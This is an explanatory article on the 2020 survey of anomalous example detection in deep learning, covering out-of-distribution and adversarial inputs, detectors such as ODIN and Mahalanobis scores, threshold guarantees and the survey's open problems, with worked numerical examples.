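# "Anomalous Example Detection in Deep Learning": the 2020 survey by Bulusu, Kailkhura, Li, Varshney and Song

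## What the survey covers and what it calls an anomalous example

*Anomalous Example Detection in Deep Learning* (2020), by Saikiran Bulusu, Bhavya Kailkhura, Bo Li, Pramod Varshney and Dawn Song, surveys methods for detecting inputs on which a trained neural network's output should not be trusted. A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. It tends to do well on new inputs that resemble those examples, but on others it can be badly wrong while reporting near certainty. For example, a network trained to sort photographs into cats and dogs will label a photograph of a teapot as one or the other, because those are its only possible answers. The survey covers detectors for such unfamiliar inputs and for inputs deliberately designed to cause errors.

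Bulusu and Varshney worked at Syracuse University, Kailkhura at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Li at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, and Song at the University of California, Berkeley. The US Department of Energy sponsored the work. The authors had in mind scientists and engineers who use deep learning (neural networks with many layers) in what they call high-regret applications, where a wrong decision has serious consequences. Their examples are wasted experiments in drug testing, missed chances to observe a rare phenomenon, and risks to health and safety when someone certifies a part.

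The survey first appeared as a preprint on 16 March 2020, and Livermore issued a conference report under the same title, *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* (2020), dated 15 April. The peer-reviewed article followed in volume 8 of the journal IEEE Access, pages 132330–132347. Its text differs slightly from the preprint, as the Department of Energy's record of *Anomalous Example Detection in Deep Learning* lists four papers on the Internet of Things that are missing from the preprint. The conference report's cover names the 42nd IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, in Princeton in May 2020. The 42nd symposium was held online in May 2021, and its *Accepted Papers* does not include the survey, so the cover does not show that anyone presented the survey there.

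Bulusu and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first broad overview of detectors for both unintentional and intentional anomalies in deep learning. Earlier surveys covered older statistical models or neural networks used as detectors, whereas this one is about protecting the network itself. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) similarly claim in *Out-of-Distribution Data* to be the first to analyse the intersection of the two problems. Both claims can be true, because the 2020 survey sets two bodies of research side by side, while the later one examines methods that deal with unfamiliar and hostile inputs together.

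### The simplest detector

Most of the survey covers post-hoc detectors, which are tests added to an already trained network. Each detector computes an anomaly score, a number for how unusual an input looks, and rejects the input if the score passes a threshold.

The simplest such test needs nothing beyond the network's own output. A classifier ends with one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. If *z*ₖ is the logit for class *k*, then

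*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the largest of these probabilities as a detection score. They treat a high value as a sign that the input is familiar and a low value as a sign that it is misclassified or out-of-distribution.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, and a detector rejects any input whose largest softmax probability is below 0.8. A familiar input with logits (4, 1, 0) has a largest probability of 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.94, so the detector accepts it. An input with logits (2, 1.5, 1) has a largest probability of 0.51, so the detector rejects it. An object from none of the three classes could produce logits of (10, 2, 0). Its largest probability would be 0.9996, so the detector would accept it with a higher score than the familiar input.

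Softmax can give an anomalous input a high probability, largely because its exponential turns modest differences between logits into large differences in probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%. A user who read that figure as confidence would be badly misled, and a threshold of 0.8 would let much of the noise through.

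The method works better than this suggests, because real digits tend to score higher still. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured the separation with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input outscores a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. They found 90% for digits against noise, and 95% for a classifier of small colour photographs tested against pictures of scenes. The method did worse when the unfamiliar data resembled the training data. The AUROC was only 61% for a network that labels parts of speech, trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested against weblogs. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the 2016 paper coined the phrase "out-of-distribution detection", and its method was still hard to beat five years later.

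A more basic objection is that the softmax test measures uncertainty, not unfamiliarity. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors based on uncertainty confuse the two, and that bigger models and more data do not fix this. In the illustration above, the input with logits (2, 1.5, 1) might be a blurred picture of a familiar object, and the input with logits (10, 2, 0) might be a picture of an unfamiliar one.

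A user probably wants to catch the blurred picture too, since the network may well get it wrong. The detector then has two jobs, catching the classifier's mistakes and telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but existing detectors output a single score. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) contains a proof that the best rejection rule must trade off one job against the other.

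### Why rare anomalies make most alarms false

Even a detector that separates anomalies from ordinary inputs well can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are anomalies, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly rejecting 5% of ordinary inputs. It catches 90 anomalies and rejects 495 ordinary inputs, so only about 15% of its 585 alarms are real. The share of ordinary inputs it rejects would have to fall to about 0.9% before half of its alarms were real.

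The detector may still be useful, depending on how much trouble its false alarms cause. Only 10 of the 9,415 inputs it accepts are anomalies, or about 1 in 940, compared with 1 in 100 before. Someone certifying aircraft parts might gladly accept 495 needless inspections for that improvement, but a service that has to answer thousands of people a minute probably would not.

The AUROC does not reflect any of this, because it does not depend on how common anomalies are. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are real, averaged over all thresholds. The AUROC was 95% both for the photograph classifier tested against scenes and for a classifier of news stories tested on 12 subjects left out of its training. But the second measure was 97% in the photograph test, where 67% of the inputs were unfamiliar, and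 60% in the news test, where only 7.2% were. The data differ too, so rarity may not explain the whole gap, but it must explain a good deal of it.

### The definitions

In the conference report, Bulusu and colleagues define anomalous examples relative to the training data. In-distribution examples come from the same distribution as those data, which roughly means that the same process produces them with the same frequencies. The network should be reliable on them. Anomalous examples do not conform to that distribution, and Bulusu and colleagues sort them by origin. Unintentional anomalies are independent of the network, while intentional ones depend on it and come from an attacker who wants it to err.

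Unintentional anomalous examples are either novel or out-of-distribution (OOD). A novel example is in-distribution data of a kind absent from the training data, while an OOD example comes from a different distribution. According to the survey, people usually incorporate novel examples into the model after detecting them and usually discard OOD examples.

Neither is the same as domain adaptation, in which engineers train a model on one distribution to use it on a related one. For example, they might train a model on daytime driving and want it to work at night. They know the target distribution beforehand and use it in training. An OOD detector has no such target and is meant to flag inputs so unlike the training data that the model's answer shouldn't be trusted.

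Intentional anomalies are adversarial examples. In the textbook case, an attacker changes a picture of a panda so slightly that a person still sees a panda, but the classifier labels it "gibbon". Karunanayake and colleagues give the usual formal definition, in which the attacker looks for a change δ to the input *x* of a classifier *f* such that *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *f*(*x*) and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. The second condition limits the size of the change. With *p* = ∞, for example, no pixel may change by more than ε.

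An adversarial example does not obviously fail to "conform" to the training distribution. Researchers often assume that natural data fill only a small region of the space of all possible inputs, called the data manifold, and a panda image with invisible changes is at least very close to that region. Bulusu and colleagues themselves say that detection is difficult partly because adversarial examples are disguised as normal data. Presumably they still count these examples as anomalous because no camera would ever produce exactly that pattern of changes. If so, the anomaly is very subtle, and a detector that looks for strange-looking inputs may miss it.

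### Where the definitions strain

If anomalies are examples that do not conform to the training distribution, and novel examples are in-distribution, then novel examples are not anomalies. The practical difference between novel and OOD examples does not resolve this, because it concerns what people do with an input afterwards. If the cat-and-dog classifier is given a picture of a fox, whether the fox is novel or OOD depends on whether the owner would like a class for foxes, and no detector could work that out from the picture. Bulusu and colleagues in effect concede the point a few pages later, where they note that solutions to one problem often serve for the other and say they will use the terms interchangeably. The finer distinction is therefore of no use, but the two-way split still holds because both kinds fall on its unintentional side.

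Model dependence is a more serious matter. An attacker typically builds an adversarial example against a particular network, but the example may fool other networks too. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, cite earlier work showing that most small-perturbation attacks carry over only to models of the same family. This limit partly supports the survey's definition, but it also means that one altered image can mislead several models. Unintentional anomalies also depend on the model's training data. A picture of a *Tyrannosaurus* is OOD for a network trained without that class but in-distribution for one trained with it. It would be more accurate to say that an example is OOD relative to the training data and adversarial relative to a model or group of models.

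Some inputs are both OOD and adversarial, so they belong on both sides of the split. Karunanayake and colleagues instead arrange the field along two axes. One is semantic shift, a change in what the data mean, such as a class that was absent from training. The other is covariate shift, a change in appearance that preserves the meaning, and adversarial perturbations are small shifts of this kind. An attacker can combine the two by taking an object from an unknown class and altering it until the detector accepts it. The attacker follows the gradient of the detector's score (the direction in which small changes to the input change the score fastest), whereas the usual attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's error.

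The attacker can also do the reverse and alter an ordinary input until the detector rejects it. The classifier may still give the right answer. Taken literally, the survey's definition would then not count the input as an intentional anomaly, because the attacker hasn't forced the network into an incorrect result. That seems wrong, since anyone who can make a detector reject good inputs can stop the system from doing its job. The definition needs to cover attacks on the whole system, including the detector.

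Unaltered photographs are another category. Hendrycks and colleagues, including Dawn Song, collected 7,500 of them for a set called ImageNet-A. They downloaded pictures of 200 kinds of object from public websites, deleted every picture that an image classifier called ResNet-50 got right, then filtered the rest further and selected from them by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained after the first filter and 80 made the final set. DenseNet-121, a classifier of a different design that was not used in the selection, got about 2% of the set right. Ordinary classifiers usually get 90% or more right on normal pictures of the same objects, and the researchers put human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%.

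Their counterpart for detectors, ImageNet-O, has 2,000 pictures of things outside the classifier's classes that ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. The softmax test, applied to DenseNet-121, did little better than chance on these pictures.

These pictures are hard to place in the survey's scheme. The researchers chose them because they defeated a model, which sounds intentional. But no one designed the pictures to do so, and they mislead models of every family tested, which most deliberate perturbations do not. The survey's two marks of an intentional anomaly, an attacker's design and dependence on the model, don't occur together here. Such cases also arise without anyone selecting them. Karunanayake and colleagues describe the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 near Williston, Florida, as a natural adversarial example. The car's vision system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright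 sky.

A picture from ImageNet-O could reach a classifier by accident, or because someone had found that it gets past the detector. Its pixels and score are the same in both cases. The split sorts inputs by how they reached the classifier, which a detector cannot determine from only the input and the network's response to it. The distinction still matters to whoever installs the detector. If unfamiliar inputs arrive by chance, the share that the detector misses in a fair sample is a reasonable guide to the share it will miss in use. But if someone finds one picture that gets through and sends it repeatedly, the detector will miss it every time.

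## How the survey classifies detectors, and how the main ones work

Bulusu and colleagues classify detectors by the data available to build them. A supervised detector learns from examples labelled as in-distribution or anomalous. A semi-supervised detector has labels only for in-distribution examples, but also uses unlabelled data that may contain anomalies. An unsupervised detector uses in-distribution data alone. The tables in the preprint list 14 detectors for OOD examples (4 supervised, 3 semi-supervised and 7 unsupervised) and 13 for adversarial examples (5 supervised, none semi-supervised and 8 unsupervised).

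According to Bulusu and colleagues, supervised detectors are usually the most accurate, but they may overfit to the anomalies in their training data and miss kinds that nobody foresaw. Unsupervised detectors are more widely applicable, but they are sensitive to noise and corrupted data and often less accurate. Semi-supervised detectors use unlabelled data, which are easy to collect, to improve on unsupervised ones, but they can also overfit.

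Detectors can overfit severely to the attack they are trained on. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Bo Li, Dawn Song and colleagues (2018) tested a detector that measures how much a network's output varies when parts of the network are switched off at random. Its AUROC was 97% when it was trained and tested on the same multi-step attack, but 2.65% when it was trained on a simpler attack and tested on the multi-step one. In the second case, it almost always rated the attacked images as more normal than the harmless ones.

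The survey's other axis is the quantity that a detector measures.

| Quantity | Typical method | Strengths and weaknesses in the survey | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Estimating the density of the training data | Very poor with little data | Training |
| Distance | Comparing an input with its nearest neighbours | Needs a suitable distance measure and hand-picked settings; most measures fail in high dimensions | Use |
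| Projection | Finding the closest natural image with a generative model | Flexible and copes with high dimensions; depends on a good estimate of the data manifold | Use |
| Uncertainty | Computing the entropy (spread) of the output probabilities | Easy to implement; only as good as the uncertainty estimates | Training |

Bulusu and colleagues sort every method in their tables by labels but not by quantity. Some methods would be hard to sort by quantity.

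### From the network's output to its internal features

In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) made two changes to the softmax test and called the result ODIN.

They first divide each logit *f*ᵢ(*x*) by a number *T*, the temperature:

*S*ᵢ(*x*; *T*) = exp(*f*ᵢ(*x*)/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ(*x*)/*T*).

In most of their experiments, *T* is 1,000. With *N* classes, the largest probability is then barely above 1/*N*, so it is useless as a probability, but it can be a better detection score. The ordinary softmax probability depends mostly on the gap between the largest logit and the next largest ones. At a high temperature, the ranking of inputs depends on the average gap between the largest logit and all the others.

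Suppose a classifier has the classes dog, cat, car and truck. A photograph of a dog might produce the logits (10, 8, 0, 0), because dogs look rather like cats and nothing like trucks. An unfamiliar picture might produce (6, 2, 2, 2). The ordinary softmax test wrongly scores the unfamiliar picture higher, at 0.95 against 0.88 for the dog. At *T* = 1,000, the dog scores 0.2514 and the unfamiliar picture 0.2508, so a threshold between them would accept the dog and reject the unfamiliar picture. Liang and colleagues saw this pattern in a real network's outputs. However, raising the temperature does not correct every case. In the earlier illustration, the unfamiliar object with logits (10, 2, 0) still scores higher than the familiar input with logits (4, 1, 0).

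ODIN's other change is to alter the image slightly before scoring it:

*x̃* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ log *S*(*x*; *T*)),

where *S* is the largest probability. Each pixel value moves by ε in whichever direction makes the network more confident, so this is an adversarial attack in reverse. It helps because familiar images tend to gain more confidence than unfamiliar ones.

Liang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images. The softmax test wrongly accepted 34.7% of crops from another photograph collection, TinyImageNet. ODIN accepted 4.3%, a record in 2017. ODIN was only slightly better than the softmax test when the anomalies closely resembled the training data. With a network trained on 80 of the 100 classes in the related set CIFAR-100, ODIN accepted 81.1% of images from the other 20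 classes, compared with 84.1% for the softmax test.

ODIN is presumably an uncertainty-based method, but its computing requirements do not fit the survey's rule. It involves no training, and according to *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy* (Yu and Aizawa, 2019), it needs three passes through the network per input, while the softmax test needs one.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, looked at the network's features instead, the numbers that its layers compute on the way to the logits. They calculate the mean feature vector *μ*꜀ of each class *c* and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score of an input with features *f*(*x*) is

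*M*(*x*) = max꜀ −(*f*(*x*) − *μ*꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*꜀).

This is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the features vary little. For example, suppose a class has mean (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features with variances 4 and 0.25. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 3²/4 = 2.25 and 3²/0.25 = 36, so the detector treats (0, 3) as far more anomalous.

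Lee and colleagues then add a small perturbation like ODIN's, compute the score at several layers, and combine the scores with weights that a simple classifier learns from examples. They tested a network trained on CIFAR-100 against pictures of scenes, again accepting 95% of ordinary images. Their detector caught 90.9% of the scenes, compared with 45.6% for ODIN.

The Mahalanobis score is a distance, but Lee and colleagues point out that it also measures the logarithm of a probability density if each class's features follow a bell-shaped distribution. It could therefore go under either distance or probability on the survey's second axis. It also fits awkwardly into the division between unintentional and intentional anomalies, because Lee and colleagues designed it for both and reported record results on both, but the survey lists it only in its table of OOD detectors.

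### Choosing the threshold

Setting a threshold to accept 95% of ordinary inputs fixes the rate of false alarms, but not the share of anomalies that get through. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018), Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues showed how to control the share of anomalies caught. Their guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that it holds with high probability and up to a small error. One of their examples is a classifier that identifies insects in freshwater samples, which sometimes contain species it was not trained on.

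Their method needs a clean dataset and an unlabelled mixture in which a known share α of the examples are anomalies. Let *F*₀(*s*), *F*ₘ(*s*) and *F*ₐ(*s*) be the fractions of clean, mixed and anomalous examples with anomaly scores of at most *s*. Since the mixture consists of ordinary and anomalous examples,

*F*ₘ(*s*) = (1 − α)*F*₀(*s*) + α*F*ₐ(*s*), and so *F*ₐ(*s*) = [*F*ₘ(*s*) − (1 − α)*F*₀(*s*)] / α.

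This gives the distribution of the anomalies' scores without identifying which examples are anomalies. To catch 95% of the anomalies, Liu and colleagues choose the highest threshold at which *F*ₐ is no more than 5%.

For example, suppose that 10% of the mixture is anomalous, and that 95% of the clean examples and 86% of the mixture score below some *s*. Then *F*ₐ(*s*) = (0.86 − 0.9 × 0.95) / 0.1 = 0.05, so a threshold at *s* catches 95% of anomalies and rejects 5% of ordinary inputs. If sampling error had turned the 86% into 87%, the estimate would have been 15% instead of 5%. Dividing by α magnifies such errors, so the method needs a great deal of data when anomalies are rare. Liu and colleagues proved that each dataset is large enough if its size *n* satisfies

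*n* > ½ ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] · (1/ε)² · ((2 − α)/α)²,

where ε is now the tolerated error in the detection rate and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With both at 0.05, this comes to about 315,000 examples if 10% of the mixture is anomalous, and about 35 million if 1% is.

The bound is loose, and the method caught close to the intended 95% of anomalies on five real datasets with roughly 1,500 to 14,000 examples each. In theory the guarantee holds however bad the underlying detector is, but a bad detector raises more false alarms. On six standard datasets, the method rejected between 3.6% and 26.9% of ordinary inputs. The guarantee also requires future anomalies to come from the same distribution as those in the mixture, so Liu and colleagues say it is unsuitable against an attacker.

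Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, offer a test that controls false alarms and needs no anomalies at all. (The Song here is Yang Song, not the survey's Dawn Song.) They trained a generative model called PixelCNN on clean images. It estimates how probable an image is by predicting each pixel from the ones before it and multiplying the results. For a new image, they count the number *T* of the *N* training images that are no more probable, and compute

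*p* = (*T* + 1) / (*N* + 1).

If 4 of 999 training images are no more probable than the new one, then *p* = 5/1000, or 0.005. Only about one ordinary image in 200 should rank that low. A detector that rejects images with *p* of at most 0.05 should therefore reject about 5% of ordinary images, as long as the probabilities the model assigns to new ordinary images are distributed like those of its training images. Song and colleagues found that the two distributions very nearly matched.

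In their experiments, adversarial images typically had probabilities several orders of magnitude below those of clean ones, although PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the classifier. They also tried changing each image slightly to make it more probable before classifying it, which raised accuracy under the strongest attack on CIFAR-10 from 32% to 70%. However, random noise also lowers an image's probability, even when it has little effect on the classifier, so the rank test detects unusual images whether or not they are dangerous.

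### Whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold

The rank test depends on adversarial examples being improbable, and the survey contains conflicting statements about this. Bulusu and colleagues begin their chapter on adversarial examples by saying that the altered image is sure to lie on the data manifold because the changes are imperceptible. Later in the chapter they review projection methods, which assume that an attack pushes the image off the manifold and that moving it back undoes the attack. One such method searches a database of billions of photographs for the image's nearest neighbours, and another, from a paper Kailkhura co-wrote, searches with a generative model.

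Strictly speaking, the opening statement is wrong, because imperceptibility limits how far an image moves but not in which direction. If the manifold were a line on a sheet of paper, a point could leave it by moving slightly sideways. A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and if natural images fill only a thin region of that space, most small changes will move an image out of the region. Ma and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing that adversarial examples lie off the manifold but close to it.

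Their own detector exploits that gap by measuring local intrinsic dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in which the data spread out around a point. Doubling the radius around a point takes in about twice as many neighbours if the data lie on a line, four times as many on a plane and eight times as many in a solid. An adversarial example can move in directions that natural images do not, so its surroundings should seem to have more dimensions. Ma and colleagues estimate the number from the distances *r*₁ to *r*ₖ between an example and its *k* nearest neighbours, with *r*ₖ the largest:

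LID(*x*) = −[(1/*k*) Σᵢ ln(*r*ᵢ/*r*ₖ)]⁻¹.

The estimate is about 1.4 for three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, and about 7.1 for three at distances 3, 3.5 and 4. A high value means the nearest neighbours are all about equally far away.

The detector makes one estimate for each layer of the network, using the input's 20 or 30 nearest neighbours among 100 normal training images. A simple classifier, trained on normal, noisy and adversarial images, then uses these estimates to decide whether the input is adversarial. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was 98.9% against the strongest attack of the time, compared with 93.8% for a detector that combined density and uncertainty. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, soon found that the measure was ineffective when the attacker had built the examples on a different network.

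The rank test, local intrinsic dimensionality and projection would have little to detect if adversarial examples lay on the manifold, so their success against standard attacks is good evidence that those attacks produce examples off it. But an attacker can also use examples that are on the manifold. The unaltered photographs in ImageNet-A are on it by any reasonable definition, and they still fool classifiers. Projection would barely change them, so it would do little to stop an attacker who searched for such photographs.

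### Where the classification by labels breaks down

Bulusu and colleagues class ODIN as unsupervised and the Mahalanobis detector as supervised, but both were tuned on OOD images, so ODIN is supervised by the same standard. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN by holding out 1,000 images from each OOD dataset and choosing the temperature and perturbation size that worked best on them. Lee and colleagues tuned the Mahalanobis detector in much the same way, with 1,000 in-distribution and 1,000 OOD images. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) describes ODIN's tuning as a search through 21 perturbation sizes, repeated for each OOD dataset, and proposes a version that avoids it.

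The best defence of the survey's label is that the choice of tuning images seemed to matter little. When Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on random noise, it still accepted only 4.3% of the TinyImageNet crops. But Lee and colleagues' results suggest that both ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector depended heavily on being tuned with the right anomalies. When they used adversarial images instead of OOD ones to tune the detectors for a network trained on CIFAR-100, the share of house-number photographs that ODIN caught fell from 62.7% to 12.2%, below the softmax test's 20.3%. The Mahalanobis detector's share fell from 91.9% to 41.9%.

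A method's label can also depend on its version. Without the perturbation and the extra layers, the Mahalanobis score needs no anomalies, so it is unsupervised. In a test of a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as the anomalies, this version caught 54.5% of them and the full version 96.4%.

Yu and Aizawa give a network two classifiers and train them to agree on labelled images and disagree on unlabelled ones. A large disagreement about an input marks it as anomalous. They call the method unsupervised, but the survey classes it as semi-supervised, which is correct by the survey's definitions because the method uses unlabelled data that may contain anomalies. Since the training changes the network, the method is not a post-hoc detector and belongs among the survey's miscellaneous techniques. The unlabelled images are also normally the test images. In one comparison the method's AUROC was 99.6%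 and ODIN's was 90.7%, but ODIN was not given the test images in advance.

The survey also classes the method in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) as semi-supervised. A generative model may assign a high probability to an unfamiliar input simply because its background is familiar. The method therefore compares the input's probability under the main model with its probability under a background model, which raised the AUROC on bacterial DNA to 0.755. The background model is trained on deliberately corrupted in-distribution data, so the method uses no unlabelled mixture. Bulusu and colleagues allow semi-supervised methods to use extra "information" instead of data, and they may have counted the insight that backgrounds can mislead. But every detector relies on some insight of this kind, so counting it would leave no detectors in the unsupervised class.

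| Method | Class in the survey | Extra data it uses | Class by the survey's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Unsupervised | Known OOD images, for tuning | Supervised |
| Mahalanobis score | Supervised | Known OOD or adversarial images, for tuning | Supervised; unsupervised in its plain form |
| PAC threshold | Semi-supervised | Unlabelled mixture | Semi-supervised |
| Two disagreeing classifiers | Semi-supervised | Unlabelled mixture, for retraining the network | Semi-supervised, but not post-hoc |
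| Likelihood ratio | Semi-supervised | None to train its models | Unsupervised |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Supervised | Adversarial images | Supervised |
| Rank test | Unsupervised | None | Unsupervised |

Only one of the three methods in the semi-supervised class clearly belongs there, and it is a way to set the threshold for an existing detector. Liu and colleagues, who proposed it, applied it to the softmax test. A clearer classification would separate the data a method needs for its score, its settings and its threshold.

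Labelled examples are also easier to get for the half of the survey on adversarial examples than for the half on OOD examples. OOD examples have to be found, and those found may not resemble the ones the detector meets in use. But anyone with a network and some ordinary images can make labelled adversarial examples by running a known attack. Lack of data is therefore no obstacle to building a supervised detector of adversarial examples, although the detector may still fail against a new attack.

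Later surveys divide the field by the kind of anomaly instead. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* covers four problems that would all count as unintentional anomalies in the 2020 scheme, and it too describes ODIN as post-hoc. Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish semantic shift from covariate shift. Their division is better for working out what a detector might miss, but someone choosing a detector still needs to know what data it requires.

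## The open problems the survey named, and what became of them

Bulusu and colleagues end with five open problems: whether combinations of detectors beat single ones, how to define anomalies more broadly, how to go beyond image classification, how to evaluate detectors, and what theory can establish about their limits.

### Combining detectors

Bulusu and colleagues conjecture that an ensemble of several detectors would outperform any one of them because their strengths are complementary. They offer modest evidence for this, listing different strengths for each category of method and describing one detector of adversarial examples that combines density with uncertainty. Its developers reported an accuracy of 85–93%, higher than with either quantity alone.

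An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes, and on unfamiliar inputs they often do. In *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues computed 11 scores for each input to a network trained on CIFAR-10: a Mahalanobis score and a measure of unusual feature correlations at each of five layers, plus one score based on the logits. The fourth layer's scores were good at catching house numbers, while Mahalanobis scores from the second, third and fifth layers were good at catching the other three kinds of anomaly.

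Rejecting an input whenever any detector does would raise too many false alarms. If five independent detectors each wrongly reject 10% of ordinary inputs, together they reject 41%. Magesh and colleagues therefore turn each score into a *p*-value, as in the rank test, but using held-out ordinary images. They sort the *K* *p*-values and reject the input if, for any *i*, the *i*th smallest is at most

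α*i* / (*KC*), where *C* = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*).

Here α is the tolerated false alarm rate and ε is a safety margin. With *K* = 5, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, a single *p*-value of 0.004 is enough for a rejection, and so are five *p*-values of 0.02. Magesh and colleagues proved that with enough held-out images, the false alarm rate very probably stays below α, no matter how the scores depend on one another.

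At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the combination caught 97.0–98.0% of anomalies, depending on the type of anomaly. The best single method caught 92.3–96.0% and the worst 73.2–81.2%. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (2024) applies the same idea to the layers of a network, with five ways of combining the *p*-values.

Li and colleagues got less encouraging results with networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Adding the Mahalanobis and softmax scores helped some networks detect pictures of textures, but gave no clear advantage on two other sets. Addition is crude because an anomaly that raises one score and lowers the other may leave the sum unchanged, but a more elaborate combination was not consistently better either.

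They also give a reason combining may fail. They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 53.7%. The logits are computed from the same features, so adding a logit-based score can't supply information the features lack.

For adversarial examples, evidence against the conjecture predates the survey. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined three detectors, two of which are in the survey's tables, and found that an attacker who knew about the detectors could evade all three with changes too small to see. The detectors' weaknesses also overlapped. One detector was based on density, and more than 90% of the images made to evade either of the other two also evaded it, but only about 20% of the images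 made to evade it also evaded the others. Dawn Song co-wrote both papers, but the survey's preprint does not cite the earlier one.

Meng, Su and colleagues reply in *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong* that an ensemble can work if it has enough varied members. Their system, *ATHENA* (2020), trains many classifiers on differently transformed images and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. They agree that two or three transformations are rarely enough against every attack. Their result supports the survey's conjecture only indirectly, because they combine classifiers rather than detectors.

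The conjecture has therefore held up much better for unintentional anomalies than for intentional ones. An attacker can look for weaknesses that the detectors share, whereas an unfamiliar input gets past all of them only by chance.

### Anomalies that are not independent

Most detection research is about individual anomalies. Bulusu and colleagues point out that real anomalies can be more complex, and suggest studying collective and contextual ones. A collective anomaly is a group of inputs that are unusual together even if each is ordinary, such as a thousand identical login attempts. A contextual anomaly is ordinary in some circumstances but not in others, such as 30°C in Oslo in January. A detector that scores each input separately will miss the login attempts, and it can catch the temperature only if the input includes the place and date.

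Their main example comes from Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*. Tests of a classifier normally assume that someone draws the inputs independently, but an attacker can submit ordinary inputs until the classifier makes a mistake, then repeat that input indefinitely. If the classifier's normal error rate is *r*, finding a mistake takes 1/*r* attempts on average. Over *m* inputs, the error rate under attack is therefore about

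(*m* − 1/*r*) / *m*.

With an error rate of 2% and 10,000 inputs, the attacker needs about 50 attempts to find a mistake and can use the other 9,950 to repeat it, which raises the error rate to 99.5%. To keep the error rate under attack at 5%, the classifier could make only about one mistake per 9,500 ordinary inputs.

A post-hoc detector makes little difference. Suppose it catches 90% of the classifier's mistakes, so that only 0.2% of inputs produce an undetected mistake. The attacker then needs about 500 attempts, and the error rate over 10,000 inputs is still 95%.

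The problem is more serious when attackers can fail without consequences. Goodfellow contrasts a face-recognition system at a guarded entrance, where a failed attempt may lead to arrest, with a detector of fake images online. An attacker can upload many fakes from anonymous accounts, see which ones pass, and spread one of those widely.

Bulusu and colleagues write that current defences cannot stop this simple scheme. That is true of defences that stay fixed after training, but Goodfellow also describes a simple one that changes with use. It remembers every input and refuses to classify any input twice, which brings the error rate back to 2% or less. He presents it only as an illustration. It would wrongly reject an e-mail sent to two people, and an attacker could get around it by varying the input slightly or by using a copy of the model to find many different misclassified inputs beforehand.

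Unknown unknowns, the kinds of anomaly that nobody foresaw, are harder still. Bulusu and colleagues suggest that domain generalisation, training a model to work in settings absent from its training data, could help. But a model that handles a new setting well has less need to flag it, and generalisation and detection can conflict. Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain about a large set of unfamiliar images. This improved its detection of most unfamiliar classes, but reduced its accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed.

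They also tried giving a classifier an extra class for everything unfamiliar. The ordinary classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the training examples for the extra class were cups and skyscrapers. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The extra class worked only for anomalies similar to those in the training data, so it helps little with unknown unknowns.

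### Beyond image classification

Most of the detectors in the survey are for image classifiers. Bulusu and colleagues call for work on text, graphs and other kinds of data, and on tasks such as object detection, control and planning. Other applications are also vulnerable to attack. They cite a study in which altered transactions cut the average precision of a fraud detector from 90% to as low as 20%, and another in which attackers got 63% of malware samples past a classifier.

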